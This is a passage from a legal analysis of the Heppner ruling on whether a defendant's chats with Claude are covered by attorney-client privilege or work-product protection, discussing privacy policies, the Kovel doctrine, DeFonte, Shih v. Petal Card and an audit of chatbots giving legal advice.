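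Stein was also ruling on privacy in discovery, where a judge weighs it against the relevance of the material and often orders people to hand over confidential records, such as medical files, under restrictions. By contrast, a valid claim of attorney-client privilege normally defeats the demand however relevant the document is. The order does help the government in one way, because it shows that strangers can obtain chats from the company in a lawsuit unrelated to the people who wrote them. But it does not establish that a chat with an AI service can never be confidential enough for privilege.

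### Typing in what a lawyer said

Heppner had typed information from his lawyers into Claude. Rakoff says in a footnote that even if some of it was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had shared it with any other outsider. Rakoff adds that, given Anthropic's privacy policy, Heppner could not reasonably expect his inputs to stay confidential.

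These two reasons have different consequences. If giving text to any outside company waives the privilege, the company's terms don't matter, and a lawyer who emails advice through a commercial service would risk waiving it too. If the waiver depends on the privacy policy, a service with stricter terms might preserve the privilege. Rakoff does not say whether either reason would be enough alone.

Rakoff also leaves open how much privilege a client gives up by repeating a lawyer's words to an AI service. Suppose a lawyer mentions in an hour-long meeting that prosecutors have interviewed the client's former assistant, and the client types that fact into Claude. On Rakoff's reasoning, prosecutors can read that line of the chat. The more serious question is whether they can then ask about the rest of the meeting.

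Langan and colleagues describe the decision as a finding that Heppner waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. This gives the footnote on waiver too much weight. Rakoff mainly held that the exchanges had never been privileged, and he rejected the work-product claim without discussing waiver, which has a different test for work product.

### Email and cloud storage

Lawyers and clients routinely discuss cases by email, and email providers reserve the right to disclose messages, at least when the law requires it. If reserving any such right destroyed confidentiality, hardly any email could be privileged. The argument that Anthropic's policy makes chats non-confidential therefore needs some limit.

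Rakoff's argument might apply only to companies with broad power to disclose users' data. A company that may disclose data whenever it sees fit offers less secrecy than one that, like a bank, may do so only under legal compulsion. According to Milbank lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government, Google's terms limited disclosure to what was reasonably necessary to comply with the law, legal process or an enforceable government request, while OpenAI could disclose chats at its sole discretion and Anthropic in any way the law allowed. Google also warned users that human reviewers might see what they typed. Rakoff stressed that Anthropic could disclose data without a subpoena, so he may have had a limit like this in mind. On that reading, his argument covers Heppner's chats but not ordinary email.

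The Milbank lawyers also think consumer chatbots probably fall outside the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts what civil litigants can demand from email and cloud providers and requires the government to get a warrant or court order for emails. As evidence, they cite the order on the 20 million logs, which they think the Act would likely have forbidden if it applied.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers chatbots. Courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than twenty years, even though a computer is at the other end, and they have counted search queries as the contents of such communication. She thinks prompts and replies plainly qualify too. The government seems to agree, since a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant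 for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may only have copied the paragraph from his usual template. OpenAI's stated policy is to give user content to law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, while xAI also mentions subpoenas in its policy.

Her view of the Act seems more persuasive. The Milbank lawyers infer a good deal from Stein's order, which, according to the published summaries, was based on relevance and privacy, not on the Act. If she is right, the privacy policy does not fully describe the confidentiality Heppner could expect, because prosecutors would have needed a warrant to get his chats from Anthropic. This would not make the chats privileged, since a warrant like the one the FBI had for his house is enough to read even a diary. But the need for a warrant would make it harder to infer from the policy alone that he had no reasonable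 expectation of confidentiality.

### Open and closed tools in *Munir*

Britain's Upper Tribunal considered the subject three months before *Heppner*, on November 17, 2025, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), usually known as *Munir*. The case was about immigration lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. One of them told the judges that he had also pasted emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the writing, and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarize.

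The Upper Tribunal called ChatGPT an "open source" tool and said that a lawyer who gives it confidential letters is putting their contents "on the internet in the public domain." In its view, this breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. It said "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot can summarize documents without these risks.

Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that the services the judges called open-source are actually proprietary products that companies run on their own servers. An open-source model that someone downloads and runs at home may be the most private option.

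The tribunal's statement about the public domain is a more serious mistake, because it treats one company's access to a text as if it were publication to the world. A document that a lawyer pastes into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, but it does not appear on a public web page. Chats do sometimes become public. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 370,000 Grok conversations that public links exposed, but that was a failure, not the normal result of typing a prompt.

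The barrister Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, points out that neither side had argued about confidentiality and that the judges heard no evidence about how the technology works. He regards the remark as obiter, meaning that it was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. He also notes that Copilot, like ChatGPT, sends documents to computers outside the law firm. He attributes the difference between them to Microsoft's business terms, which bar the company from keeping the documents, training on them or letting its staff read them.

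Fields does not think lawyers' chats with public chatbots are confidential just because a language model converts text into long lists of numbers. Some people argue that this conversion leaves the provider with nothing readable, but he replies that researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from such numbers. A simpler objection is that companies running services like ChatGPT keep the transcripts. OpenAI could offer the copyright plaintiffs 20 million conversations because it had stored them in readable form.

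His practical test is whether the provider reserves the right to let a person see the data, which is a better dividing line than "open" and "closed." Many consumer services would fail this strict test even with training turned off, because they let staff review flagged conversations.

### Four ways to use the same model

A client who wants help preparing for a meeting with her lawyer could use a consumer AI account with training on, the same account with training off, her employer's enterprise account, or a model on her own laptop. The table uses Anthropic's current arrangements for the consumer accounts, and its last column covers only confidentiality under the attorney-client privilege.

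| Arrangement | What happens to her text | Has a court decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training on | Anthropic may train on it and keep it for five years | Yes, in *Heppner*, as Rakoff described the facts |
| Consumer account, training off | The normal retention period is 30 days, but Anthropic keeps its powers to disclose | Perhaps, in *Heppner*, under the terms Rakoff cited |
| Enterprise account with a no-training contract | The contract limits what the provider may keep, use and disclose | No, though the Upper Tribunal commented favorably on Copilot |
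| Model on her own computer | No company receives it | No |

If training is on, a model could in principle repeat part of her text to a stranger. Fields thinks there is little chance of anyone retrieving one document from a model trained on billions, and that the disclosure that matters is the upload itself. Turning training off removes most of this risk and shortens how long the company keeps her chats. But the Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government stress that the companies keep broad powers to disclose chats even after a user opts out. Rakoff relied on those powers at least as heavily as on training, so he would probably have ruled the same way if training had been off.

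Rakoff may already have ruled on an account with training off. If Heppner wrote under the policy cited in the opinion and never opted in to training, it was off for his account. A later judge could still treat the question of such accounts as undecided, because Rakoff believed the service trained on its users' chats.

An enterprise account gives a user a much better argument for confidentiality. Goodwin's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) describes the usual terms, under which the data remains the customer's property, the provider does not use it to train models for others, and the customer gets more control over retention and access. According to Mireshghallah and Li, some enterprise customers also negotiate agreements under which the provider keeps no data. The Milbank lawyers are confident that using such a service would not count as disclosure to a third party under *Heppner*. Their view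 goes a little further than the opinion, since Rakoff relied partly on the use of a third-party platform and, in a footnote, compared Anthropic to any other third party.

A client would need to check which contract applies, because product names can mislead. In March 2026, the Milbank lawyers listed Claude Team among several business products that consumer privacy policies can govern. Anthropic has since stated that its July 2026 consumer changes do not apply to Team accounts. Experts and the company can give different impressions of the same product, so a client in a hurry could easily get it wrong.

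Her employer's account has another drawback if the company is also under investigation and she has hired her own lawyer. The company controls the account's data, including any privilege over it, and its interests may conflict with hers. The Milbank lawyers suggest that her own lawyer give her a separate enterprise account.

None of the nine rulings in Charlotin's database of decisions on AI and disclosure, as of May 2026, settled whether an enterprise account is confidential enough for attorney-client privilege. Some of the judges distinguished between kinds of AI tool, but they did so in protective orders about how parties handle each other's documents. The decisions that favored AI users mostly concerned work product. So did a New York state decision that became public in June 2026 and quashed a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to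 Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

A user who runs a model on her own laptop avoids the confidentiality problem, provided the software does not send her text elsewhere. No company receives the text, so prosecutors have no privacy policy to quote, and her chats are about as confidential as a document saved on her own disk. Heppner would have had a far stronger argument for confidentiality if he had used such a model. He would still have had to answer the objection that the software was not his lawyer, and the FBI could still have seized the laptop.

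## Seeking legal advice and acting for a lawyer

The third element of attorney-client privilege is that the communication was made to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner had not used Claude for this purpose, but said the issue "perhaps presents a closer call." The defense argued that Heppner had communicated with Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel."

That phrase comes from prosecutors' notes of a phone call with the defense on February 2, 2026. *A.I. Privilege, Heppner, and How Did the Court Learn About the Absence*, by Berman, reproduces the notes. According to them, Ben O'Neil of Quinn Emanuel, Heppner's law firm, said that his client had entered the government's allegations and things his lawyers had told him into Claude. O'Neil called Claude a "vehicle to consolidate thoughts" and said Heppner had created every report to discuss with counsel. He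 also admitted, according to the notes, that the firm had not directed the searches. The strongest evidence both for and against Heppner on the question of his purpose therefore comes from prosecutors' notes of one call, and Rakoff cites no statement from Heppner himself.

Rakoff reasoned that because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the relevant question was whether he "intended to obtain legal advice from Claude," not whether he later shared the results with his lawyers. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, so the privilege claim failed on this element too.

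The defense wanted a different question answered. According to O'Neil, Heppner wanted advice from Quinn Emanuel and used Claude to prepare for it. It is also hard to see how any client could win on Rakoff's version. If Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, the privilege does not cover it because Claude is not a lawyer. If he didn't, he fails the element as the judge worded it.

This step has a decent defense. The privilege protects particular communications, and the purpose of one does not carry over to another. If a client asks a friend for legal theories, that conversation is not privileged, even if he plans to discuss them with his lawyer. But on this defense, the purpose element adds very little, because the claim fails on whom the client was talking to, which Rakoff had already decided.

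### Claude's disclaimer

The government attached a screenshot to its motion as evidence that Claude disclaims legal advice. Prosecutors had asked, "Can Claude provide legal advice?" Claude's answer included "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations," and recommended consulting a qualified attorney. According to Berman, the government also argued that the service's terms disclaimed any attorney-client relationship.

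The screenshot is good evidence that a user should not mistake Claude for an attorney. It is much weaker evidence of what Heppner wanted, because people often ask for advice from someone who has just said he isn't a lawyer. It also doesn't show what Heppner received. His own lawyer described reports on defense strategy that sound a lot like legal advice.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to actual legal problems. Rules against the unauthorized practice of law generally let anyone provide general legal information but allow only lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. The researchers collected 65 court decisions about non-lawyers accused of breaking these rules in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each case into a first-person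 account of the victim's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers.

They put these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's location and three times without it, and collected 26,910 responses. A language model then labeled each response, using instructions based on the judges' reasoning. Its labels matched those of two human annotators only moderately well, with agreement scores of 0.62 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The humans scored 0.78 with each other. The percentages are therefore approximate.

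Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 88.5%. They found that 81.0% of responses referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organization. The two figures add up to 139.4%, so at least 39% of the responses did both. A chatbot's recommendation to see a lawyer is therefore poor evidence that it is not giving legal advice.

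Newer models gave legal advice more often. They also seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, but that trend could be chance (p = 0.077). In its 2023 constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic told them to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice. It dropped that instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice more often than the October 2025 model Claude Haiku 4.5 in 60 of the 65 cases, and its overall rate was 35.6 percentage points higher. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

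Heppner used Claude in 2025, under the older policy, so the disclaimer may be more accurate for the Claude he used than for today's. The audit does not show what Claude told him, because it did not cover white-collar criminal defense and its prompts were designed to draw out advice. Ordinary conversations probably contain less advice.

Proof that Claude had given Heppner legal advice would not have saved his privilege claim, because the advice would have come from something other than his lawyer. Under the leading case on lawyers' helpers, the privilege does not cover such advice.

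### The accountant as interpreter

That case began with a tax investigation. Kovel, a former Internal Revenue agent with accounting skills, worked for a New York tax law firm. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, wanted to know why Hopps had sent Kovel a statement of his assets and liabilities. Kovel refused to answer, citing attorney-client privilege, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

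On appeal, Kovel argued that everything a client told a law firm's employee was automatically privileged. The government argued that nothing a client told an accountant ever was. Judge Friendly rejected both positions in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). He started from a client who does not speak the lawyer's language, and imagined four arrangements:

- the lawyer sends the client to an interpreter for a literal translation;
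- the lawyer knows a little of the language and has a more fluent employee in the room;
- the client brings along someone to do the same job;
- the lawyer sends the client to a fluent non-lawyer, who interviews him and writes a summary, perhaps drawing on his own knowledge.

Friendly saw no good reason to protect some of these and not others. He added that accounting can be a foreign language to lawyers too. If an accountant sits in while a client explains a complicated tax problem to his lawyer, the accountant's presence should not destroy the privilege, whether the lawyer or the client hired him. The privilege should also apply if the lawyer tells the client to explain the problem to the accountant first, so that the accountant can interpret it for the lawyer. This extension of the privilege to people who help a lawyer give legal advice is called the Kovel doctrine.

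The privilege applies only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice. If "the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's," Friendly wrote, there is no privilege. A taxpayer who goes to his own accountant first has no privilege in those conversations, even if he later consults a lawyer about the same matter. Friendly admitted that some people would find this line rather arbitrary, and remarked that trial judges could hardly leave such decisions "to computers." He sent the case back because nobody had established how Hopps came to communicate with Kovel instead of with one of the lawyers.

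Heppner looks a lot like the taxpayer who goes to his own accountant first. Rakoff cited *Kovel* only when discussing what might have happened if counsel had directed the searches, but *Kovel*'s passage about that taxpayer supports his result better than the disclaimer does.

Heppner's best reply relies on a footnote in which Friendly left open whether a client's talks with his accountant might be privileged if the accountant were acting as the client's agent to pass information to the lawyer. O'Neil's description of the reports comes close to this. But courts have kept the category small. According to McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025), it covers only helpers the client needs in order to communicate with the lawyer, usually translators or interpreters, and Heppner could communicate with Quinn Emanuel without Claude.

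The Second Circuit later said in *Ackert* that *Kovel* can apply when an accountant's role is "to clarify communications between attorney and client." The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware cited much the same standard in 2025. A program that organizes a client's jumbled account might meet this standard, but one that supplies a defense the client had not thought of is adding something new, which is hard to describe as clarifying.

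### When the lawyer asks for the work

Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The privilege could then have covered the exchanges. This remark matters to lawyers who want to use AI with their clients, but it was not part of the holding, because nobody claimed that counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, and it does not bind later courts.

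Rakoff cited *United States v. Adlman* (Leval, 1995), in which a lawyer had asked for the work and the privilege claim still failed. Sequa, an aerospace manufacturer, was planning to combine two of its subsidiaries. Monroe Adlman, a lawyer and Sequa's vice president for taxes, asked an accountant at Arthur Andersen to write a memo on the tax consequences. Sequa later claimed a tax loss of about $290 million from the transaction, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the 58-page memo. Adlman said he had needed the accountant to interpret tax rules that he did not know well enough.

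The trial judge did not accept that the accountant had been working for the lawyer, and the Second Circuit upheld that finding. Leval noted that Andersen was already Sequa's auditor and regular adviser. It had billed for the memo together with its other work and had sent its recommendations straight to the company's management. Andersen had also produced all the written analyses of the tax consequences. Almost no evidence from the time showed that this task was different. Sequa relied mainly on sworn statements that people with an interest in the case had prepared for the litigation four years later.

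The Second Circuit reviewed the trial judge's decision deferentially, so *Adlman* does not mean that such a memo can never be privileged. But the client has to prove that the helper was helping the lawyer give advice, preferably with records made at the time, and a lawyer's request alone is not enough. For an AI service, a short email from the lawyer explaining the task and why she needs it would be far more persuasive than a recollection after an arrest.

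Rakoff's remark leaves several other questions undecided:

- **Whether software can be an agent.** He had just written that the privilege requires a trusting human relationship, which nobody can have with Claude. Interpreters and accountants are people. And if counsel's direction could bring Claude within the privilege, the fact that Claude is not an attorney cannot dispose of every claim, because Kovel was not an attorney either.
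- **What counts as direction.** Friendly allowed for a lawyer who directs a client to an accountant "either in the specific case or generally," so a standing instruction might be enough. Merely knowing that a client uses Claude probably would not be.
- **Whether the account matters.** *Kovel* requires the client to communicate in confidence, so a lawyer who sends a client to a consumer account may still lose because of the privacy policy.
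- **What happens elsewhere.** The First Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Boston, only assumed for the sake of argument in *Cavallaro* that it would adopt *Kovel*. It left open whether the lawyer or client must always be the one who hires the accountant.

### Sending a document to a lawyer, and writing one for her

Heppner eventually gave the contents of the AI Documents to his lawyers. But Rakoff wrote that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client shares them with counsel. He relied on *Gould v. Mitsui* (1987), a Second Circuit decision holding that a document that would not be privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged merely because the client transfers it to his lawyer.

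The rule prevents a company from putting its account books beyond a grand jury's reach by storing them at a law firm. Judge Kearse (1992) described a dispute of this kind, in which a company's president objected to a subpoena for company records held by the law firm Paul Weiss. The trial judge ordered the firm to comply after finding that the records were not communications between attorney and client.

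Notes that a client writes for a lawyer are harder to classify, partly because she may never give them to the lawyer. The Second Circuit's *United States v. DeFonte* (2006) is the main authority on them in New York's federal courts. Francia Collazos kept a journal while she was an inmate at a Manhattan jail, and prosecutors later planned to call her as a witness against a guard, Nicholas DeFonte. Officials mistakenly took the journal from her cell, and it ended up with the U.S. Attorney's Office. DeFonte's lawyer asked to see it, and Collazos claimed attorney-client privilege.

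The Second Circuit distinguished two kinds of entry in the journal. Some recorded Collazos's private conversations with her lawyer, and the judges held that these were privileged unless she had waived the protection. The others described incidents with DeFonte and meetings with prosecutors, and Collazos said she had written them to discuss with her lawyers. The judges thought that protecting every writing made "with an eye toward legal representation" would extend the privilege too far, but that protecting none would discourage clients from preparing for meetings. They concluded that an outline of what a client wants to discuss with counsel is privileged if the client then does so, even if she never hands over the paper.

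In the Second Circuit, then, the bank robber in Roth and Wexler's example could keep prosecutors from reading the diary passage that records what he told his lawyer, unless he had waived the protection.

A privilege claim can fail if the client never raised the matter with her lawyer. In *Hoyle v. Dimond* (2011), a federal court in western New York considered a privilege claim over a notebook of to-do lists and telephone numbers. It found no indication that the notebook's owner had conveyed any of the information to his lawyer.

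*DeFonte* makes the result in *Heppner* look less inevitable. Nobody had directed Collazos to keep a journal, so a client does not need a lawyer's instruction to write privileged notes. The notes are privileged only if the client later discusses them with counsel. Rakoff wrote that sharing the chats with counsel would not help Heppner even if he had intended to do so from the start. But *DeFonte* requires roughly that a client write something in order to discuss it with counsel, and then discuss it.

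*Gould* concerns documents that were not privileged to begin with, so it does not explain why Heppner's documents were different. The distinction therefore depends on Rakoff's other reason, that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude. That reason depends in turn on the disputed question of whether Claude is an outsider or a writing tool. If it was only a tool, Heppner has a real argument under *DeFonte* for whatever he wrote himself and then discussed with counsel.

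### A test based on what the client did

Curl and Kshirsagar want courts to decide whether AI chats are confidential based on the facts of each case, not the provider's terms. Courts would consider whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The Google Docs decisions that Elizabeth Guo collected on the *Harvard Law Review* blog support their position.

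*DeFonte* also helps them. The trial judge had reasoned that Collazos could not have intended her journal to be confidential because she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her cell. The Second Circuit called this an error because an inmate's protection against searches and her privilege are separate questions. It suggested asking instead whether she had handled the notes so carelessly as to negate her intent to keep them confidential. Since the guards' power to search her cell at any time did not settle whether she intended confidentiality, it is fair to ask why Anthropic's power to disclose chats should settle that question for its users.

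The Second Circuit's reasoning does not fully apply to Heppner, because he chose to type his thoughts into a company's service, whereas Collazos did not choose to give her journal to the guards. The more serious objection to a fact-based test is that clients will describe their purpose in whatever way helps them. Anyone whose chats the police have seized can say he was preparing to see his lawyer, and the people best placed to contradict him may not have read the chats.

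A judge can deal with some of this through in camera review, a private inspection of the disputed documents. The trial judge in *Adlman* accepted the tax memos for such review, and Friendly observed that nobody in *Kovel* had proposed showing the judge a letter in which Hopps may have explained his purpose. Rakoff mentions no such inspection of the AI Documents and treats all thirty-one alike. Reading them might have shown whether they looked like outlines for a meeting, requests for legal theories, or a mixture. This would take more of a court's time and make the result harder for clients to predict. But the *DeFonte* judges thought it was worth holding a hearing to sort through one inmate's journal, and Rakoff had only thirty-one documents to review.

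Heppner might well have lost even under this test, and Curl and Kshirsagar accept that result. They worry mainly about clients who use AI to talk to their lawyers.

### Translation by AI

Curl and Kshirsagar argue that under *Heppner*, a defendant who uses an AI translator loses the attorney-client privilege. They report that human interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour for legal work and that translators of legal documents charge $0.20 to $0.40 a word. At those rates, translating a 2,000-word account of a case would cost $400 to $800. If AI translation destroys the privilege and human translation preserves it, a client who cannot afford a human translator has to give up either the privilege or much of the conversation with his lawyer.

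Rakoff did not rule on translation, and his reasoning about purpose would not rule out privilege for it, because a client who has her words translated for her lawyer wants the lawyer's advice, not the translator's. The Kovel doctrine is built on the example of interpreters, and Friendly protected a client who brings one along, whether or not the lawyer suggested it.

The danger comes from what Rakoff wrote about confidentiality. If typing privileged information into Claude waives the privilege "just as if" the client had told any other third party, then asking Claude to translate that information waives it too, at least on a consumer account. Rakoff could have avoided this by making an exception for software that only conveys a client's words to her lawyer. He did not mention one, though the case did not involve translation. Curl and Kshirsagar therefore overstate what the case decided, but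 their worry about its reasoning is justified.

### An importer's memo

The owner of a small import business learns that prosecutors suspect her of undervaluing goods to avoid customs duty. Portuguese is her first language. She has hired a lawyer and wants to explain to him in a memo how she priced each shipment and to ask whether her customs broker's mistakes could be a defense.

If she writes it by hand for the meeting, shows it to nobody else and then discusses it with her lawyer, the memo fits *DeFonte* almost exactly. Prosecutors can still question her broker and examine her invoices. If she never raises the subject, she probably has no privilege in the memo, even though she wrote it for her lawyer.

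If she produces the memo with Claude on her own initiative, her claim fails under Rakoff's reasoning, even if she takes the memo to her lawyer the next morning. A judge who followed Curl and Kshirsagar's test might give some weight to her having prepared it for counsel. Even then, her claim would be stronger for her own account of the shipments than for a theory about the broker that Claude suggested.

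Her position improves if the lawyer asks her to use Claude, though how much depends on what he asks for. He might email her that he cannot follow her pricing records, and ask her to have Claude turn them into a table on his firm's enterprise account so that he can advise her. Claude's role would then be close to that of the accountant in *Kovel*, and the email would be the kind of record that Sequa lacked. If he instead tells her to ask Claude what defenses she has, and then forwards the answer to her without adding anything, prosecutors could argue that the advice was Claude's. The court in *Heppner* did not have to decide either situation.

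Finally, she might write the memo herself in Portuguese and have an AI service translate it. She needs the translation to communicate with her lawyer, and it adds no legal theory of its own, so this is the strongest case for treating an AI service as a helper under *Kovel*. It also doesn't depend on her lawyer having told her to do it. But if she used a consumer account with terms like those in *Heppner*, a judge who followed Rakoff could still find that she had disclosed the memo to an outsider. That objection would not apply if she ran the translation program on her own computer.

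## Whether a client's own preparation is work product

The work-product doctrine may protect a document that attorney-client privilege does not, because it does not require communication with a lawyer. Heppner's AI Documents seem to fit this doctrine better than the privilege, since he apparently wrote them in anticipation of litigation. Rakoff accepted for the sake of argument that he had, but rejected the claim because Heppner had not prepared them "by or at the behest of counsel" and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff did not say whether meeting one of these requirements would have been enough.

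Under the behest requirement, a lawyer must have made the document or asked someone else to make it. Heppner could not meet it, since his lawyers had conceded that he acted of his own volition. They had also conceded, perhaps unnecessarily, that the reports affected their strategy only afterwards. According to prosecutors' notes that Berman reproduces, O'Neil said every report was based on information that counsel had discussed with Heppner. Such a report can reveal what the lawyer thinks is important. But the defense hardly developed this point, and according to an account that Berman quotes, Heppner's counsel told the court he had not known his client was creating the documents.

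Prosecutors argued that the work product doctrine protects material prepared by or for "a party's attorney or representative," and not "a layperson's independent internet research." Their description leaves out the party himself, and Heppner's claim depended on whether the doctrine also covers material that a party prepares.

### The cases on lawyers' thinking

The behest requirement comes from a Second Circuit decision by Judge Raggi (2003). Prosecutors investigating possible foreign bribery had asked Switzerland for bank records but received only some of them. A grand jury then subpoenaed the law firm Akin Gump, which represented the company Mercator and its chairman, for any records it held on thirty Swiss accounts. The firm argued that its choice of which records to collect would reveal its defense strategy. It lost because it had neither shown the records to a judge nor explained the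 strategy to him in private.

Raggi wrote that the doctrine protects materials "prepared by or at the behest of counsel." She was explaining why a bank's records do not become work product when they arrive at a law firm. Nobody in the case asked the court to protect something a client had written, so it is unclear whether she meant to exclude such documents.

Raggi also wrote that two procedural rules, one civil and one criminal, partly codify the doctrine. She described the civil rule as covering documents prepared "by or for counsel," and the criminal rule as covering those made by a defendant's attorney or the attorney's agents. Both summaries leave out the client. The civil rule also covers documents prepared by a party, and the criminal rule also covers those made by the defendant. The omission didn't affect the Swiss bank records in her case, but it matters a great deal for a report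 that a defendant wrote himself.

Rakoff's second requirement has a similar history. He wrote that protection for material in a client's possession depends on a "real, rather than speculative, concern" that disclosure would expose counsel's thinking. As Raggi explains, the Second Circuit used this test for a narrow exception, under which a lawyer's selection of other people's documents can count as work product. The test makes sense there because a lawyer's choice of twelve bank statements from thousands might reveal her plans, even though a single statement would not. But applying the test to a client's own analysis assumes that only a lawyer's thinking can be work product, which is the point in dispute.

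Rakoff cites several other decisions that support his general view that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' mental processes, but they are less clear about whether it protects clients' own work. In its 1998 decision in *Adlman*, the Second Circuit discussed a party that prepares documents analyzing whether to do something almost certain to get it sued, and thought the civil rule should protect those documents. In 2007, the court repeated the behest formula in *In Re Grand Jury Subpoena*, a dispute over a client's own recordings. But the trial judge had found that the government showed a substantial need for the recordings, which would have been unnecessary if they had no protection.

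### The text of the civil rule

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which applies to civil suits in federal court, ordinarily keeps an opponent from obtaining documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative." The rule lists attorneys as one kind of representative, along with consultants, insurers, agents and others. On an ordinary reading, the rule covers a document that a party writes alone to prepare for a lawsuit.

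The history supports this reading. Before 1970, some courts had held that the protection did not cover a party's own documents. According to Wright and Miller, the standard treatise on federal procedure, a 1970 amendment extended the protection to those documents.

An opponent can still get the documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Rule 26(b)(3) therefore gives a party's own notes much less protection than the attorney-client privilege would. Rakoff's opinion does not mention the rule.

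### *Shih v. Petal Card*

At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers relied on *Shih v. Petal Card, Inc.*, a decision by another judge in the same courthouse, Magistrate Judge Moses (2021). Cassandra Shih claimed that a friend had cut her out of a credit company that was her idea. She had exchanged more than a thousand emails and other messages with her husband, Lane Kauder, and withheld 461 of them as work product. The defendants argued that these could not be work product "without an attorney to direct the work."

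Moses held that there is no such requirement. She read the civil rule as having three elements: the material must be a document or tangible thing, someone must have prepared it in anticipation of litigation, and that person must be a party, a party's representative, or someone working for either. The messages met all three, whether Shih or Kauder had written them.

Rakoff describes Kauder as a man "who was then her lawyer, and later became her husband," but in Moses's account the marriage came first. Kauder was a law student when he married Shih in May 2017, and he joined the New York bar in January 2019. Moses had already ordered Shih to produce the messages from before the marriage. Her ruling protected emails from the summer of 2017, when Kauder was not yet a lawyer. *Shih* is therefore closer to Heppner's situation than Rakoff suggests.

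The defendants had cited *Bice v. Robb*, a 2013 Second Circuit order that Rakoff also cites, in which the judges refused to protect documents that were not the work of someone acting as the plaintiffs' attorney. Moses declined to follow it because the judges had given the issue one sentence in an order that does not bind later courts. She preferred *Wultz v. Bank of China*, a 2015 decision in which Magistrate Judge Gorenstein said that work product protection does not require an attorney's direction. That statement did not decide the case. *Recurring Challenges to Privilege And Work Product Doctrine* (Spiro and Mogul, 2015) explains that Gorenstein still refused protection because nobody had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation.

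Moses's decision did not bind Rakoff, who respectfully disagreed with it. In his view, protecting work that no lawyer directed undermines the policy behind the doctrine, which is to give lawyers a zone of privacy for developing their theories. He quoted this policy from *Parneros v. Barnes & Noble*, but Moses had cited the same page of that decision for the three elements, under which a party's own document qualifies.

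Rakoff is right that the doctrine began with a lawyer's papers, in *Hickman*, but the drafters of the 1970 amendment chose words that also include the party. The Supreme Court's worry that much would "remain unwritten" applies to clients too, since they are less likely to write frankly about their weak points if the other side can read what they write.

### Whether a criminal case is different

*Shih* was a civil suit and *Heppner* a criminal prosecution, so Rule 26(b)(3) governed only *Shih*. That difference would have given Rakoff a simple reason not to follow *Shih*. Langan and colleagues report that McCormack and Klapper accuse him of failing to recognize that the civil rule governed *Shih*. The accusation is fair, but it helps Heppner less than they suppose, because if Moses's result depended on a civil rule, Rakoff could have accepted her decision and still ruled against Heppner.

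Instead, Rakoff rejected her reading of the doctrine, and his reasoning is not limited to criminal cases. Suppose a nurse is suing her hospital over unpaid overtime and, without being asked by her lawyer, writes a timeline of her shifts with notes on which ones she can prove. If the hospital demands the timeline, Rule 26(b)(3) protects it unless the hospital can show substantial need. On Rakoff's account of the doctrine's purpose, it would have no protection. A civil court that followed him would have to explain why the rule's phrase "by or for another party" does not cover documents a party prepares herself.

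It would also be odd for a criminal defendant to have less protection than the nurse. The Supreme Court wrote in *Nobles* that the doctrine is even more vital in criminal cases. Raggi repeated this and called the protection in a pending prosecution "even stricter." She was referring to a rule of criminal procedure that Heppner's lawyers also cited.

### The criminal discovery rule and the search warrant

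Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs discovery in criminal cases. A defendant who requests and receives certain evidence from the government must let prosecutors see some of his own, mainly items he intends to use in his case at trial. Rule 16(b)(2)(A) exempts "reports, memoranda, or other documents made by the defendant," or by his attorney or agent, during the case's investigation or defense. The exemption does not require a lawyer to have asked for the document.

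Rakoff held that the rule was "inapplicable on its face" because prosecutors had obtained the AI Documents through the FBI's search, not by requesting them in discovery.

If the agents had missed the reports and prosecutors had later asked for them in discovery, Heppner could probably have refused. He would not have had to produce them unless he planned to use them at trial, and the discovery exemption seems to describe them almost exactly. Prosecutors could not have overcome the exemption by showing they needed the documents, because its only exception is for scientific or medical reports. It also extends to a case's investigation, and Heppner already knew he was the target of one, so he would have had a response if prosecutors argued that reports written before the indictment came too early to qualify.

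A grand jury subpoena would have served the government better. According to Raggi, neither the civil nor the criminal rule strictly applies to such a subpoena, so a judge would have had to rely on the work-product doctrine that courts developed. Heppner would then have faced the same argument about whether he acted at the behest of counsel.

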